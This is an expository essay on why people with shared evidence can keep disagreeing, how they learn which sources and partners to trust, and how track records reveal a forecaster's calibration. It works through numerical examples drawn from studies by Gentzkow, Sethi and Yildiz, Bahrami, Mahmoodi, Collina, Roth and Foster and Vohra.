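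In the middle two rows the tails are fat. Only the ratio of the distances matters there, and fifty points is five times ten points however sure Ben is. His odds stay at 5 to 1 or 25 to 1, and some disagreement remains for good. (One summary list in the paper has the two cases the wrong way round, but the derivation is clear.)

Acemoglu and colleagues point out that fat tails arise naturally when people don't know how uncertain to be. For example, a normal curve becomes the fat-tailed t-distribution when its spread is unknown. This is a good reason to take fat tails seriously, but not to expect a gap of 50 points. With a density that falls as 1/distance², Ben ends only four points below Anna, and the gap shrinks as their expected frequencies get closer.

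A critic should therefore challenge the assumption about how people's doubts are spread. An even spread is sometimes sensible. If Ben worries that the instrument reacts to clay, 70% wet readings are not evidence about water either way. But if he worries that the manufacturer exaggerated its sensitivity, 70% is good evidence of an aquifer, and he would be wrong to ignore it.

The example is also odd because Anna is nearly certain there is an aquifer if 70% of the readings are wet, but returns to 50% if 80% are. Acemoglu and colleagues think more evidence for a claim can make it less likely. Suppose a university president is deciding whether to promote someone with three articles in a journal that she has heard publishes only exceptional work. Five articles would make her keener, but two thousand would make her wonder whether the journal is really that selective. Similarly, nuclear residue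 at three sites suggests a secret weapons programme, but residue everywhere in a country suggests a faulty test. They also construct a case in which more wet readings never lower anyone's probability of an aquifer. Lasting disagreement is still possible there, but less certain. If both people start at 50%, each gives it a probability of one half.

Cowen and Hanson would probably object to a different assumption, that neither Anna nor Ben treats the other's figure as evidence about the instrument. Anna knows that Ben expects 80%, and he knows that she expects 70%. If they did treat these figures as evidence, and settled on the same mixture of the two bands, they would agree whatever the readings showed. So Acemoglu and colleagues have shown that shared evidence need not remove a difference in how people interpret it, but they take that difference as given. Whether it is reasonable depends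 on where it came from, and it may well be reasonable if Anna and Ben trained on different instruments.

### Judging sources by one's own reasoning

People get most of their evidence from other people and have to decide whom to believe. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2025) ask in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* how someone learns which sources are accurate if she never finds out the truth.

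Each period brings a new question, such as how well masks prevent infection or how much fraud there was in an election, and the answer is a number. A reader called Rosa thinks about the question herself and also sees what a source reports. Each question also has a political slant, the answer that would suit conservatives. On average, the slant is unrelated to the truth.

A source's accuracy is the correlation between its reports and the truth, and its bias is the correlation between its reports and the slant. (A correlation of 1 means that two things move together perfectly, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that they move in exactly opposite directions.) Rosa's own reasoning also has an accuracy, which is only 0.2, and a bias, which is 0.1, slightly to the right. She knows her accuracy, but she is certain that her bias is zero.

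She can't compare a source with the truth, so she compares it with her own conclusions. Truth and slant are unrelated, and the model has no other common cause of error, so

correlation with her reasoning = own accuracy × source accuracy + own bias × source bias.

Rosa is sure that the last term is zero. She therefore divides the correlation by her own accuracy to find the accuracy of the source, which gives

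inferred accuracy = true accuracy + (own bias ÷ own accuracy) × source bias.

Rosa's bias divided by her accuracy is 0.5, so she counts half of a source's rightward bias as accuracy. Her neighbour Leo is like her except that his bias is 0.1 to the left.

| Source | True accuracy | Bias | Correlation with Rosa's reasoning | Accuracy Rosa infers | Accuracy Leo infers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
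| Right-leaning | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Neutral | 0.6 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Left-leaning | 0.3 | −0.8 | −0.02 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

Rosa comes to prefer the right-leaning source to a neutral one that is twice as accurate, and Leo prefers the left-leaning one. (Gentzkow and colleagues assume for this case that the sizes of a source's accuracy and bias add up to at most 1, so that nobody ever sees a correlation she thought impossible. The slanted sources here slightly exceed this, although the inferred 0.7 is perfectly possible. With a bias of 0.7, the right-leaning source would meet the condition, and Rosa would infer 0.65, which is still more than 0.6.)

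A small bias has a large effect because Rosa's reasoning is very noisy. Even a perfect source would have a correlation of only 0.2 with her reasoning, so she has to treat small differences in correlation as important. The neutral source's correlation is only 0.02 lower than the right-leaning source's.

When Rosa gives the right-leaning source a trust of 0.7, she moves her opinion more than twice as far towards its reports as she should. On a scale where ignoring all sources gives an average squared error of 1, the neutral source would reduce her error to 0.64. Following the right-leaning source raises it to about 1.07, so she would be better off reading nothing. Leo makes the same mistake in the other direction, with the same average error. If the slanted sources have nothing in common except truth and slant, Rosa's and Leo's opinions have a correlation of about −0.55, so when she revises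 her opinion upwards, he usually revises his downwards. If only the neutral source existed, they would trust it equally and agree.

More evidence doesn't help Rosa, because her mistake isn't caused by small samples. As she follows more questions, she measures the correlations of 0.14 and 0.12 more precisely and becomes surer that the right-leaning source is better. She would need something like 20,000 questions to tell those two correlations apart with any confidence, though a few hundred would be enough for her to see that she agrees with the right-leaning source more often than with the left-leaning one. The formula therefore gives the level of trust Rosa approaches as she follows more questions, but most real readers will still be far from that level, and their opinions of their sources will depend a good deal on chance and on what they thought at the start.

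Gentzkow and colleagues also consider readers who know which answer suits which side. Rosa notices that her conclusions tend to match the conservative ones. Since she is sure that she isn't biased, she infers that conservatives are usually closer to the truth, with a correlation of 0.5 when it is actually zero. She now thinks the neutral source has a leftward bias of about 0.35, and the right-leaning one a bias of about 0.5 instead of 0.8. A Pew Research Center survey cited in the paper found a similar pattern, with 75% of conservative Republicans saying they trusted Fox News for political news and 77% of liberal Democrats saying they distrusted it. But many other theories predict the same pattern, so the survey is a weak test of this one.

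### Could Rosa admit that she might be biased?

The assumption most open to challenge in this model is Rosa's certainty that her own reasoning is unbiased. It is close to what Cowen and Hanson call a self-favouring prior, since she accepts that any other source may be biased but not that she may be. Gentzkow and colleagues defend the assumption with psychological evidence that people overlook or underestimate their own biases. They also show that similar results hold if people allow for a small enough bias in their own reasoning.

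Their other defence is that a person has to trust something. If Rosa had no yardstick for judging sources, she could never rule out that a given source was perfectly accurate, useless, or wrong every time. Her yardstick could be her own reasoning, but it could also be what her mother says, the Bible, or scientists.

Suppose Rosa modestly allows that her bias might be as large as 0.1. She can then explain the correlation of 0.14 in at least two ways: the source has an accuracy of 0.7 and she is unbiased, or it has an accuracy of 0.3 and she and the source share a bias. She cannot learn which is right from any number of further reports. Modesty would therefore have some value, because she would lose her false certainty, but she still would not know whom to believe.

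Hu, Kovach and Li (2023), in *Learning News Bias*, reach a similar result for people who are wrong about familiar sources. In their model, a source's report is the truth plus a fixed bias plus random error. Suppose a reader is certain that her usual newspaper is neutral, when in fact it leans one unit to the right. If this is the only source she is wrong about, and its random errors vary as much as the truth does, she will come to see every unfamiliar source as half a unit further left than it is, and her own estimates will be half a unit too far right. They show that the size of this distortion doesn't depend on the unfamiliar sources, so adding more of them, of any quality, won't reduce it. One source whose slant she understands might help her more, even if it is poorly informed. Sethi and Yildiz have modelled this trade-off between how well informed a source is and how well the reader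 understands its slant.

### Overconfidence

So far, Rosa has known how accurate her own reasoning is. Gentzkow and colleagues also consider the case where she has to learn this from the data, and they find that she can become overconfident.

Suppose a perfectly accurate, neutral source appears. Rosa's conclusions have a correlation of 0.2 with its reports and 0.1 with the political slant. She is sure that politics doesn't influence her, so she has to explain both correlations by her accuracy. The lowest accuracy that would account for them is the square root of 0.2² + 0.1², or about 0.22, which is slightly higher than her actual accuracy of 0.2. The overestimate can be much larger. If her accuracy were 0.05 and her bias still 0.1, she would have to estimate her accuracy as at least 0.11, more than double its actual value.

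If the best source available were the neutral one with 0.6 accuracy, the data would not force her to overrate herself. A better source can therefore make a biased reader more overconfident. An unbiased reader never becomes overconfident in this way, and the data never force anyone to underrate themselves.

Rosa also can't fully separate her own accuracy from that of her sources. A correlation of 0.12 could mean that her accuracy is 0.2 and the source's is 0.6, or that hers is 0.4 and the source's is 0.3. She can only use what she believed about her own accuracy at the start to choose among the values the data allow.

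### Seeing diverse sources

Rosa and Leo's views may drift apart because each follows a like-minded source. Gentzkow and colleagues find that having both people read everything can reduce their disagreement, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

Their example has three sources, one neutral and two with equal and opposite biases. Bias is the only cause of error, so the neutral source is perfectly accurate. Disagreement ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means Rosa and Leo always reach opposite conclusions. The figures below are for people with an accuracy of 0.2 and a bias of 0.1 who start with roughly the right idea of their own accuracy.

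| Bias of the two slanted sources | Disagreement if each follows the source they trust most | Disagreement if both see all three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.20 |

When the slanted sources have a bias of 0.6, Rosa and Leo each trust the one on their own side most, and reading all three brings them closer together. When the bias is 0.9, both find the slanted sources too extreme, so they choose the neutral source and agree completely. If they then read all three, they disagree again.

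This happens because someone who sees several sources can mix them. Rosa gives extra weight to the right-leaning source until the mixture contains two parts truth to one part slant, the same proportion as her own reasoning, and she then trusts the mixture completely. She arrives at the same mixture however extreme the slanted sources are, so the last column doesn't change.

Having more sources to choose from can have a similar effect, even if each person reads only one. In an extension of the model, a news outlet without competitors chooses to be neutral, while competition brings in partisan outlets that exactly match their readers' biases.

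These results count against the idea that people disagree only because they haven't seen what the other side reads. They don't show that reading widely usually backfires, since the outcome depends on how extreme the slanted sources are compared with the readers. The results also depend on Rosa being able to work out the ideal mixture of sources from their correlations. A real reader who takes a simple average of the three would do much better, because the two slants would cancel out.

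### Counting the same evidence twice

Rosa handles evidence perfectly apart from her faith in her own neutrality, and Anna and Ben make no errors of reasoning. By contrast, Cheng and Hsiaw (2022), in *Distrust in experts and the origins of disagreement*, explain lasting disagreement by a mistake in updating called pre-screening. A person who pre-screens uses an expert's reports to judge how credible the expert is, then uses that judgment to interpret the same reports again.

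Suppose Anna hires a consultant to test for underground water. He is equally likely to be competent, in which case he is right 90% of the time, or to be guessing. She starts out 50% sure there is water, and he reports water in all three of his tests. By Bayes' rule, she should now be 87% sure of water and about 74% sure that he is competent, because someone who guesses would seldom give the same answer three times. If she pre-screens, she first raises her confidence in his competence to 74%, then uses the same three reports to update on water. She ends at 95% because she has counted his consistency twice.

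When people are unsure how credible an expert is, their first impressions have a lasting influence. Someone who has decided that an expert is good will interpret his later reports on that assumption, then treat them as evidence for it. Cheng and Hsiaw argue that this is why people who disagree about economics, climate change or medicine often disagree about the experts as well. Two people can start with the same prior, hear the same reports in a different order, and end up disagreeing about both the subject and the expert.

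The assumption most open to challenge here is that people really make this mistake. It should be fairly easy to test, unlike Ben's private doubts about an instrument, because the mistake makes people's opinions depend on the order of the evidence. Anna's and Ben's opinions depend only on the final share of wet readings, not their order, and Rosa's trust in a source depends only on the correlations she has seen. So if two groups of people receive the same reports in opposite orders and end up with different opinions, neither of those models can explain it, but pre-screening might. Such a result would also put more of the blame on the people involved, since nobody who noticed that they were counting the same evidence twice would defend it.

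## Whether people learn whom to trust from feedback

Rosa never found out which of her sources were right, but people often do. If Anna and Ben advise on wells in the same county for twenty years, they will hear each other's forecasts hundreds of times and see how each well turns out. In theory, they can learn from this how far to trust each other, whatever they believed at first, under fairly demanding conditions. In experiments, however, people have often failed to learn this.

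### Well-informed and well-understood sources

One difficulty is that people learn mostly about the sources they already listen to. *Communication with Unknown Perspectives* (Sethi and Yildiz, 2016) studies people who face a new question every period and can each consult one other person about it. They can choose someone who knows a lot about the question or someone whose way of thinking they know well. For example, a small poll from a firm with a familiar slant may be more useful than a large one from a firm whose slant is unknown.

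Suppose Clara buys land, and every month she wants to know how deep the water is at a new site. She can phone one geologist. Each geologist has a habitual expectation, which Sethi and Yildiz call a perspective, and combines it with a measurement:

opinion = (habit + e × measurement) ÷ (1 + e).

Here e is his expertise on this site, defined as 1 divided by the average squared error of his measurement. A geologist with an expertise of 1 gives his habit and his measurement equal weight. If Clara knows that he habitually expects 20 metres and he says 21, she can work out that he measured 22. If his habit might be 18 metres instead, he might have measured 24. So her doubt about his habit becomes doubt about his measurement, and the total squared error in what she learns from him is

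1/e + (variance of her doubt about his habit) ÷ e².

Say that this variance is 3.3 for a geologist she has never consulted.

| Geologist | Error in his measurement | Error from Clara's doubt about his habit | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thoroughly familiar, expertise 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stranger, expertise 2 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.33 |

Clara should phone the familiar geologist, although the stranger's measurement is twice as precise.

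Each call also teaches her something about that person's habit, because she can compare his opinion with her own information about the site. This makes his opinion more useful to her the next time, while the opinions of people she hasn't phoned become no more useful. With these numbers, after at most eleven calls to one geologist, she will never again phone somebody new, however much better informed the new person is. In simulations with the same numbers and fifteen people, each equally likely to be well or poorly informed about any question, about 90% of people ended up consulting only three, four or five of the other fourteen.

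Clara learns more about a geologist's habit when she knows the site well herself. Two buyers who start out identical can therefore end up relying on different experts, and groups can form whose members consult only each other. For the same reason, specialists favour experts from their own field, even on questions outside it.

It would seem to help if Clara drilled every site and learned the true depth. But this only tells her more about the geologists she has already consulted. By Sethi and Yildiz's formulas, she would now need at most six calls, not eleven, before she gave up on strangers for good. Feedback has made her settle *sooner*. (It does make it less likely that two buyers end up with different experts, since they draw the same lessons from the same results.)

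Clara makes the best choice available each month. Sethi and Yildiz find that people who plan ahead also settle on a small group, because getting to know one more expert soon stops being worthwhile. If strangers were more familiar to her, with the variance of her doubt below 2, she would keep trying everyone and eventually always phone the best-informed geologist. The same would happen if the geologists gradually corrected their habits as they saw the results, though this could take a very long time.

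In the model, everybody knows how much each geologist knows about each site, so Clara only has to learn each geologist's slant. Her task is easier in this important respect than that of Anna and Ben, who also have to learn how good the other is.

### Two people looking at faint images

Psychologists have tested this in the laboratory, where they can measure how good each person is at the task. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, showed pairs of people two very brief displays, each with six striped patches. In one display, a single patch had slightly higher contrast than the rest, and each person privately chose which display contained it. If they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint decision, and then they learned the right answer. A person's sensitivity is how steeply their answers shift from one display to the other as the difference in contrast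 grows.

Among fifteen pairs with similar sensitivities, joint decisions were significantly better than the better partner's own. In a second experiment with eleven pairs, Bahrami and colleagues sometimes secretly added visual noise to one partner's display. The pairs then did no better than their better member on average, and most did worse than that member when the weaker partner's sensitivity was below about 40% of the stronger one's.

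In a simple model that fits both results, each person tells the other only how confident they are, and the pair goes with whoever is more confident. If the two people's sensitivities are s₁ and s₂, the pair's sensitivity is (s₁ + s₂)/√2. If they could share what they saw and, separately, how noisy their vision was, the pair's sensitivity would be √(s₁² + s₂²), which is never lower than the better partner's.

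| Weaker partner's sensitivity (stronger partner = 1) | Pair that shares confidence | Pair that shares signal and noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| 0.4 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 1.02 |

According to *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, people convey the ratio of how strong their impression was to the noise in their vision. From this ratio alone, the listener can't work out separately what they saw and how reliably they saw it.

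This causes trouble even when both people are perfectly calibrated. Suppose one partner is five times as sensitive as the other and is 62% sure of the first display, while the less sensitive partner is 84% sure of the second. The pair goes with the second. But if the more sensitive partner hardly noticed a difference, it was probably tiny, so the other partner's strong impression was probably noise. If differences of every size were equally likely beforehand, the combined evidence slightly favours the first display, at about 54%. To work this out, the pair would have to know how sensitive each partner is in general, as well as how confident each is this time.

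Two further experiments suggest that feedback did little to teach them this. In one, fourteen pairs could see each other's choices and the right answers but couldn't communicate their confidence, and they did only about as well as their better member. In the other, eleven pairs could talk but never learned the right answers, and they still beat their better member. So when partners are about equally good, talking about their confidence helps them more than learning the right answers does.

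Later work mostly supports this. In *Group decision-making is optimal in adolescence*, pairs of younger adolescents were on average 13% more sensitive than their better member, and pairs of older adolescents were 25% more sensitive. But talking about confidence helps only if confidence goes with accuracy. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes work by Asher Koriat in which pairs kept relying on confidence when it was misleading, and did worse than a single person. Two people who both learned geography from Georgie's outdated textbook would presumably have this problem.

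### Partners of unequal ability

In the pairs with secret noise, the noise kept switching between the two people, which may have made it hard for them to notice who was better. However, *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* reports that unequal pairs were still at a disadvantage when the noise always went to the same person.

*Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures* (Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues, 2015) measured how much weight people gave to their partner's opinion in a similar task. According to Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015), the participants were 98 men from Denmark, Iran and China, and each pair judged 256 displays. Each partner gave an answer and said how confident he was. When they disagreed, the experimenters picked one of them at random to make the final decision.

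Both partners behaved as if they were about equally good, although the better one was right in about 70% of disagreements on average. When it was the better partner's turn to decide, he still chose the weaker partner's answer more than 40% of the time. The weaker partner chose the better one's answer only about half the time.

Medical Xpress presents 30% as the logical rate for the better partner to give way. That is right if he can tell from their confidence levels in which disagreements his partner is right. If he knows only the averages, he should never give way, since he would then be right 70% of the time. If he gave way in a random 40% of cases, he would be right only 54% of the time. The participants could use confidence levels, so 30% is a reasonable yardstick, though a generous one.

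Mahmoodi and colleagues then made the difference in ability more obvious by showing the participants how well each of them was doing, but the bias persisted. It also persisted when they secretly made the task harder for the weaker partner, and when they paid for correct decisions. They found no significant differences between the three countries.

These men had more feedback about each other than most colleagues get, so a lack of information can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that people may not want sole responsibility for a mistake. A weaker partner may also want to feel included, and a stronger one may not want to exclude him. If so, the men may have known quite well who was better, and their decisions would reflect these motives more than their beliefs about each other's ability. The experiment measured how they used each other's opinions, so it can't fully separate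 the motives from the beliefs.

Some changes to the procedure do help. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* reports that when experimenters gave partners a ready-made, non-verbal scale for expressing confidence, working together no longer put unequal pairs at a disadvantage, although equal pairs gained less than they did from free conversation. In *Social influence protects collective decision making from equality bias*, unequal pairs did better when they negotiated an answer without first committing to private ones. So how people exchange opinions seems to matter at least as much as whether they see the results.

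This doesn't fit very well with Cowen and Hanson's self-favouring prior, because a man convinced that he judged better than others would not give way to a weaker partner more often than he should. The weaker partners did favour themselves, but both errors follow from treating two unequal people as equals. Elga's equal weight view doesn't recommend treating them as equals, because these men had evidence that they weren't peers.

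### How little people expect to learn from others

People give much less credit to strangers they never meet. In *I know best*, Agranov, Elliott and Ortoleva (2024) asked 3,000 Americans in November 2020 whether unemployment and inflation would rise or fall that month. They then asked whether respondents would switch their answers if a large majority of another group had predicted the opposite. For some respondents, that group was economists at institutions such as the Federal Reserve and the World Bank, and for others it was people of about their own age who were taking the same survey. Correct answers could earn $10, and the economists were supposed to be making the best prediction for themselves, so respondents had no reason to suspect them of lying.

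| Who disagrees with the respondent | Would switch on unemployment | Would switch on inflation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 90% of economists | 24% | 34% |
| At least 60% of economists | 21% | 28% |
| At least 90% or 60% of peers | 14–16% | 14–16% |

The median respondent was 75% confident in their prediction about unemployment, or odds of 3 to 1. Someone this confident should switch to the economists' prediction if near-unanimity among economists is more than three times as likely when they are right as when they are wrong. Most respondents evidently didn't think it was. Even among those with below-median confidence, only 30% would follow nine out of ten economists on unemployment, and 41% on inflation. Agranov and colleagues conclude that people have a low opinion of what others know, rather than a high opinion of themselves.

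This conclusion seems mostly right, but the low opinion may be partly justified. The direction of one month's change in inflation is hard to predict, and the survey measured trust in economists, not their accuracy. The small difference between the 60% and 90% rows is harder to defend, because anyone who thinks economists know something should be more convinced when 90% of them agree than when 60% do. Political views also made a large difference. Among young, highly educated Democrats, 48% would follow the economists on inflation, compared with 18% among older, less educated Republicans.

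People in the survey answered each question once and got no feedback, so the results show what they expect from others, not whether they could learn to judge others better. But low expectations can prevent learning. Somebody who never follows the economists has little reason to check how they did, just as Clara never finds out about the geologists she doesn't phone. In five experiments in *They don't Know Better than I do*, many people preferred to rely on their own reading of a visual display when they could have used the answers of a whole group. They were more confident than the others but no more accurate, and their choice made their answers less accurate.

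People in these studies gave too much weight to a weaker partner sitting beside them and too little to a distant group of experts. In both cases, the weight changed very little with the other side's ability.

### Agreement without a common prior

Aumann's theorem assumes a common prior, so it doesn't establish whether people with different priors would end up agreeing if they did adjust fully to feedback. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the common prior with a condition that anyone can test against results. Its main example is a doctor and a predictive model that have different information about the same patients, but the theorem applies to any two forecasters who repeat a conversation every day about a new question.

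1. One party announces a probability.
2. The other party hears it and announces a probability in reply.
3. They take turns in this way, each free to revise, until the last two announcements are within some small distance of each other.
4. Both learn the outcome, and a new question arrives the next day.

The condition, called conversation calibration, applies to every round of the conversation and every pair of numbers q and p. Among the days on which one party announced q and the other then replied with p in that round, the event must happen on a fraction p.

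A forecaster can be calibrated without being conversation-calibrated. Nora, who says 50% every morning, is perfectly calibrated, but on the days when Omar says 90% and she replies with 50%, it rains 90% of the time. To be conversation-calibrated, she would have to answer his 90% with 90%.

This condition also explains why the forecasts improve. If Nora speaks first and Omar replies, the average squared error falls from her 0.25 to his 0.09. The difference is 0.16, which is the square of the 0.4 between their numbers. The same is true in general:

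fall in average squared error from one announcement to the next = average of (p − q)².

If a reply is calibrated in this sense, it is more accurate than the announcement before it whenever the two differ. Both parties meet this condition, so the error can only go down as they talk, and the forecast they settle on is more accurate than either party's first one whenever they really disagreed.

This also means they can't disagree for long. Say they agree when they are within ε of each other. If they still disagree on more than a fraction δ of all days after some round, the next announcement lowers the average squared error over all days by more than δε². That error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so there must be fewer than 1/(δε²) such rounds. Aaronson found the same limit for ideal reasoners with a common prior, but here nobody needs a prior or any idea of how the other person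 thinks.

Anna and Ben ended up at 75% and 25% on the well and stayed there. If they kept doing this at hundreds of sites, they couldn't both be conversation-calibrated, because the sites where she says 75% in reply to his 25% are the same ones where he repeats his 25%, and water can't turn up at both 75% and 25% of them. The drilling results would show whether Anna, Ben or both were wrong, and whoever was wrong would have to change.

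### What the theorem asks of each side

Collina and colleagues give an efficient method for turning any predictive model into one that takes part in the conversation and stays approximately conversation-calibrated, whoever it is talking to. An ideal Bayesian who starts from a correct prior would also meet this condition, but ordinary people might not. The men in Mahmoodi and colleagues' experiment saw how well they and their partners were doing and still didn't adjust their decisions enough.

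The argument fails if only one party meets the condition. That party's replies improve on what the other said, but the other can undo the improvement in the next round. Omar could keep saying 90% while Nora keeps saying 50%, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will ever agree. Their record would still show that Nora is the one ignoring useful information.

The condition also requires a lot of data. If both parties round their announcements to the nearest 10%, each has eleven possible announcements, so there are 121 possible pairs in every round. If the pairs were equally common, seeing each one a hundred times would take 12,100 days, or about 33 years. This overstates the problem somewhat, since some pairs will be rare, and Collina and colleagues show that it is enough to satisfy a weaker measure of calibration, which simple algorithms can do faster. But geologists who see the results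 of a few wells a year would still have far too little data.

People who only need to decide what to do can use a version that takes fewer announcements. The doctor names the treatment she would choose, without giving probabilities, and the model replies with the treatment that is best on its own forecast. With three treatments, there are only nine pairs to check. The doctor and the model agree when each one's choice is within ε of the best on the other's forecast, and on all but a fraction δ of days they agree after at most 1/(εδ) announcements. With ε and δ both set at 0.1, the limit is 100 announcements, compared with 1,000 when they exchange probabilities. This version is probably also closer to how doctors talk.

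All these results concern averages over a long series, so they don't guarantee that the two will agree about today's patient or that their shared forecast for her will be good. Collina and colleagues prove a version for a single conversation, but only for Bayesians with the same correct prior. The two therefore need a long record before it can replace a common prior.

### Correcting two forecasts against the same data

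Anna and Ben may not want to wait decades for new wells if there are already plenty of old ones. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) describes a way to settle a disagreement between two forecasting models with data that both sides accept. Nobody can observe the probability that a particular well will strike water, only whether it does. But people can observe how often large groups of wells strike water, and two models that often disagree about individual wells must also disagree about the average for some of these groups.

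Suppose Anna and Ben each write down a rule that gives a probability of striking water at every site in the county. They pick out the sites where her figure is much higher than his. On these, her average is 60% and his is 30%. They look up a few hundred of these sites where somebody has drilled, and find that drilling struck water at 50% of them. Anna's average was 10 points too high and Ben's was 20 points too low, so he raises his figure by 20 points at every site in the group. His average squared error on the drilled sites falls by 0.2², or 0.04.

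They then look for another large group of sites where they still differ, and repeat the process. Every correction makes at least one of the rules more accurate, and errors can't fall below zero, so Anna and Ben soon run out of large disagreements. Roth and colleagues show that the amount of data needed doesn't depend on how complicated the two rules are. Anna and Ben don't have to judge each other's reasoning or decide who is the better geologist, but they must let the data change their figures, including figures they reached by a method they still believe in.

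The procedure guarantees that the two rules will agree at nearly all sites, but not that they will be right. If both had given 50% for every site, as Nora's forecasts did, there would have been nothing to correct, although a better geologist could have told the wet sites from the dry ones. And even if the rules end up within one percentage point of each other at 99% of sites, the village's site may be among the other 1%. Roth and colleagues suggest putting more time and expertise into these cases, which is feasible because there are few of them.

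Both sides have to accept the data. If Anna thinks that the county's register counts damp holes as successes, or that the drilled sites were unusually promising, Ben can't use it to show that her figures are too high. They would first have to settle what the register shows, and they might distrust each other about that too. Some questions also have no comparable cases. Anna and Ben can compare thousands of wells, but there is at most one aquifer under the district, and until somebody drills deep enough to find out, there is no result for either procedure to use.

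## What a track record can show about calibration

The county's old wells have known results, so Ben can compare Anna's past forecasts with what the drillers found. He can't learn much from a single forecast. In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) ask whether a forecaster who gives rain a 25% chance was in error if it rains. Nobody can answer that until she has said 25% many times.

### How many forecasts it takes

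Suppose Anna has made n forecasts at 80%, about wells that have nothing to do with each other. Even if such claims of hers come true 80% of the time in the long run, the share in her sample will differ from 80% by chance. The typical size of the difference is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

For n independent forecasts that each have an 80% chance of coming true, the standard error of the observed frequency is 40 percentage points divided by the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many forecasts.

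Ben may want to know whether her 80% claims come true 80% of the time or only 70%. By Bayes' rule, each claim that is true multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by 8/7, and each one that is false multiplies them by 2/3. The last column gives the result if exactly 80% of her claims come true.

| Number of claims at 80% | Standard error | Odds favouring a true rate of 80% over 70% |
| --- | --- | --- |
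| 25 | 8 points | 1.9 to 1 |
| 100 | 4 points | 13 to 1 |
| 400 | 2 points | About 30,000 to 1 |

Twenty-five forecasts are close to useless for telling the two kinds of forecaster apart, because someone who is right 70% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of getting at least 19 right. With a hundred forecasts and a cutoff of 75% correct, Ben would still mistake one kind for the other about one time in eight.

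He needs far more forecasts if the wells are related. For example, if one wrong belief about the local limestone slightly affects all of Anna's forecasts, the correlation between any two results might be 0.1. A hundred forecasts would then give no better an estimate of her long-run accuracy than about nine unrelated ones, since 100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 9.

Claims at 1% are even harder to check. If Anna makes a hundred of them and is perfectly calibrated, one should come true on average, but there is a 37% chance that none will. If such events really happen 2% of the time, that chance is still 13%. Ben would typically need about 800 claims to reach the same 13 to 1 odds between 1% and 2%, and more than 8,000 to reach them between 0.1% and 0.2%. Hardly anyone makes 8,000 forecasts about rare disasters, so a person who says "one in a thousand" may be wrong by a factor of two, or much more, and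 nobody could tell from their record.

### Correcting a forecaster's next claim

Ines, a doctor, has said she was 90% sure 200 times and was right 140 times, or 70% of the time. The standard error is about three points, so bad luck can't explain the gap between 90% and 70%. The next time she says she is 90% sure, a listener should treat that as 70%.

The listener can use the same record to correct her other figures. When she states odds of 9 to 1, the record supports odds of 7 to 3, so the correction shrinks her stated log-odds to about 39% of their value. The corrections below assume that she overstates her evidence by the same factor at every level.

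| Ines says | The listener should believe |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | 54% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 70% |
| 95% | 76% |
| 99% | 85% |

Using a single factor to correct a forecaster's overconfidence assumes that the same correction works at every confidence level. That assumption needs checking, since some people are badly overconfident at 99% and quite accurate at 80%. But a single factor can be estimated from all of a forecaster's predictions together, which helps because few people have made a hundred at each level.

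If her record is short, the listener should correct by less. Suppose he has seen only twenty of her 90% claims, and fourteen were right. He also knows that doctors' 90% claims usually come true about 80% of the time. He might treat this background knowledge as worth twenty further claims, sixteen of them right. He then has 30 right out of 40, so he should read her 90% as 75%. With her full record of 140 right out of 200, the same calculation gives 71%, and the background knowledge makes little difference.

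Suppose a colleague whose record shows good calibration gives 10% for the same diagnosis, from independent evidence, and both doctors started at even odds. Taken at face value, the two figures combine to give 50%, as Anna's and Ben's did. After correcting Ines's figure, the odds are 7/3 × 1/9, or 7 to 27, which is about 21%. Ines and anyone else who accepts both records will get this answer, so she and her colleague, unlike Anna and Ben, no longer have to disagree about how much to discount each other.

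If Ines reads her own record, she may start saying 70% where she used to say 90%. A listener who still applies the old correction will then wrongly lower her 70% to 58%. The record therefore has to come only from the period since she last changed her habits, which makes it shorter.

### Calibrated forecasts from someone who knows nothing

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that even an ignorant forecaster can be calibrated. It treats forecasting as a game in which Nature picks the weather for every day in advance and the forecaster picks a rule for making forecasts.

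If a forecasting rule involves no randomness, some sequence of weather will always make its forecasts miscalibrated. For example, it could rain whenever the rule gives a chance of rain below 50% and stay dry on every other day. But if the forecaster can randomise, she can bring her stated probabilities as close as she likes to the observed frequencies, whatever the weather.

A simple rule of this kind uses only the record of her past forecasts, so she never has to look at the sky. She finds two neighbouring figures, say 60% and 70%, where it has rained on more than 60% of the days when she said 60% and on less than 70% of the days when she said 70%. Such a pair must exist unless one of her figures already matches how often it rained. It can't rain on less than 0% of the days when she says 0%, or on more than 100% of the days when she says 100%, so her errors must change direction somewhere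 in between.

She then picks one of the two figures at random, with chances that depend on the sizes of the two errors. If it rains, her record at 70% improves and her record at 60% gets worse. If it stays dry, the reverse happens. The weather can't depend on which figure she will pick, so the gain and the loss nearly cancel on average. Her total error grows much more slowly than the number of days, so her calibration score ends up close to zero.

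Real forecasters are unlikely to do this on purpose, but the proof means that a calibration curve alone shouldn't impress Ben. He should also check whether Anna's Brier score beats the score from always forecasting the county average.

### Who chose the questions

Ines could also make her record look well calibrated by choosing easy questions. Of her first hundred 90% claims, 70 came true. If she adds 200 claims that she knows are true and gives each one 90%, then 270 out of 300 will come true, which is 90%. She will still be as overconfident as before about difficult questions. Somebody else should therefore set the questions, and she should have to answer all of them.

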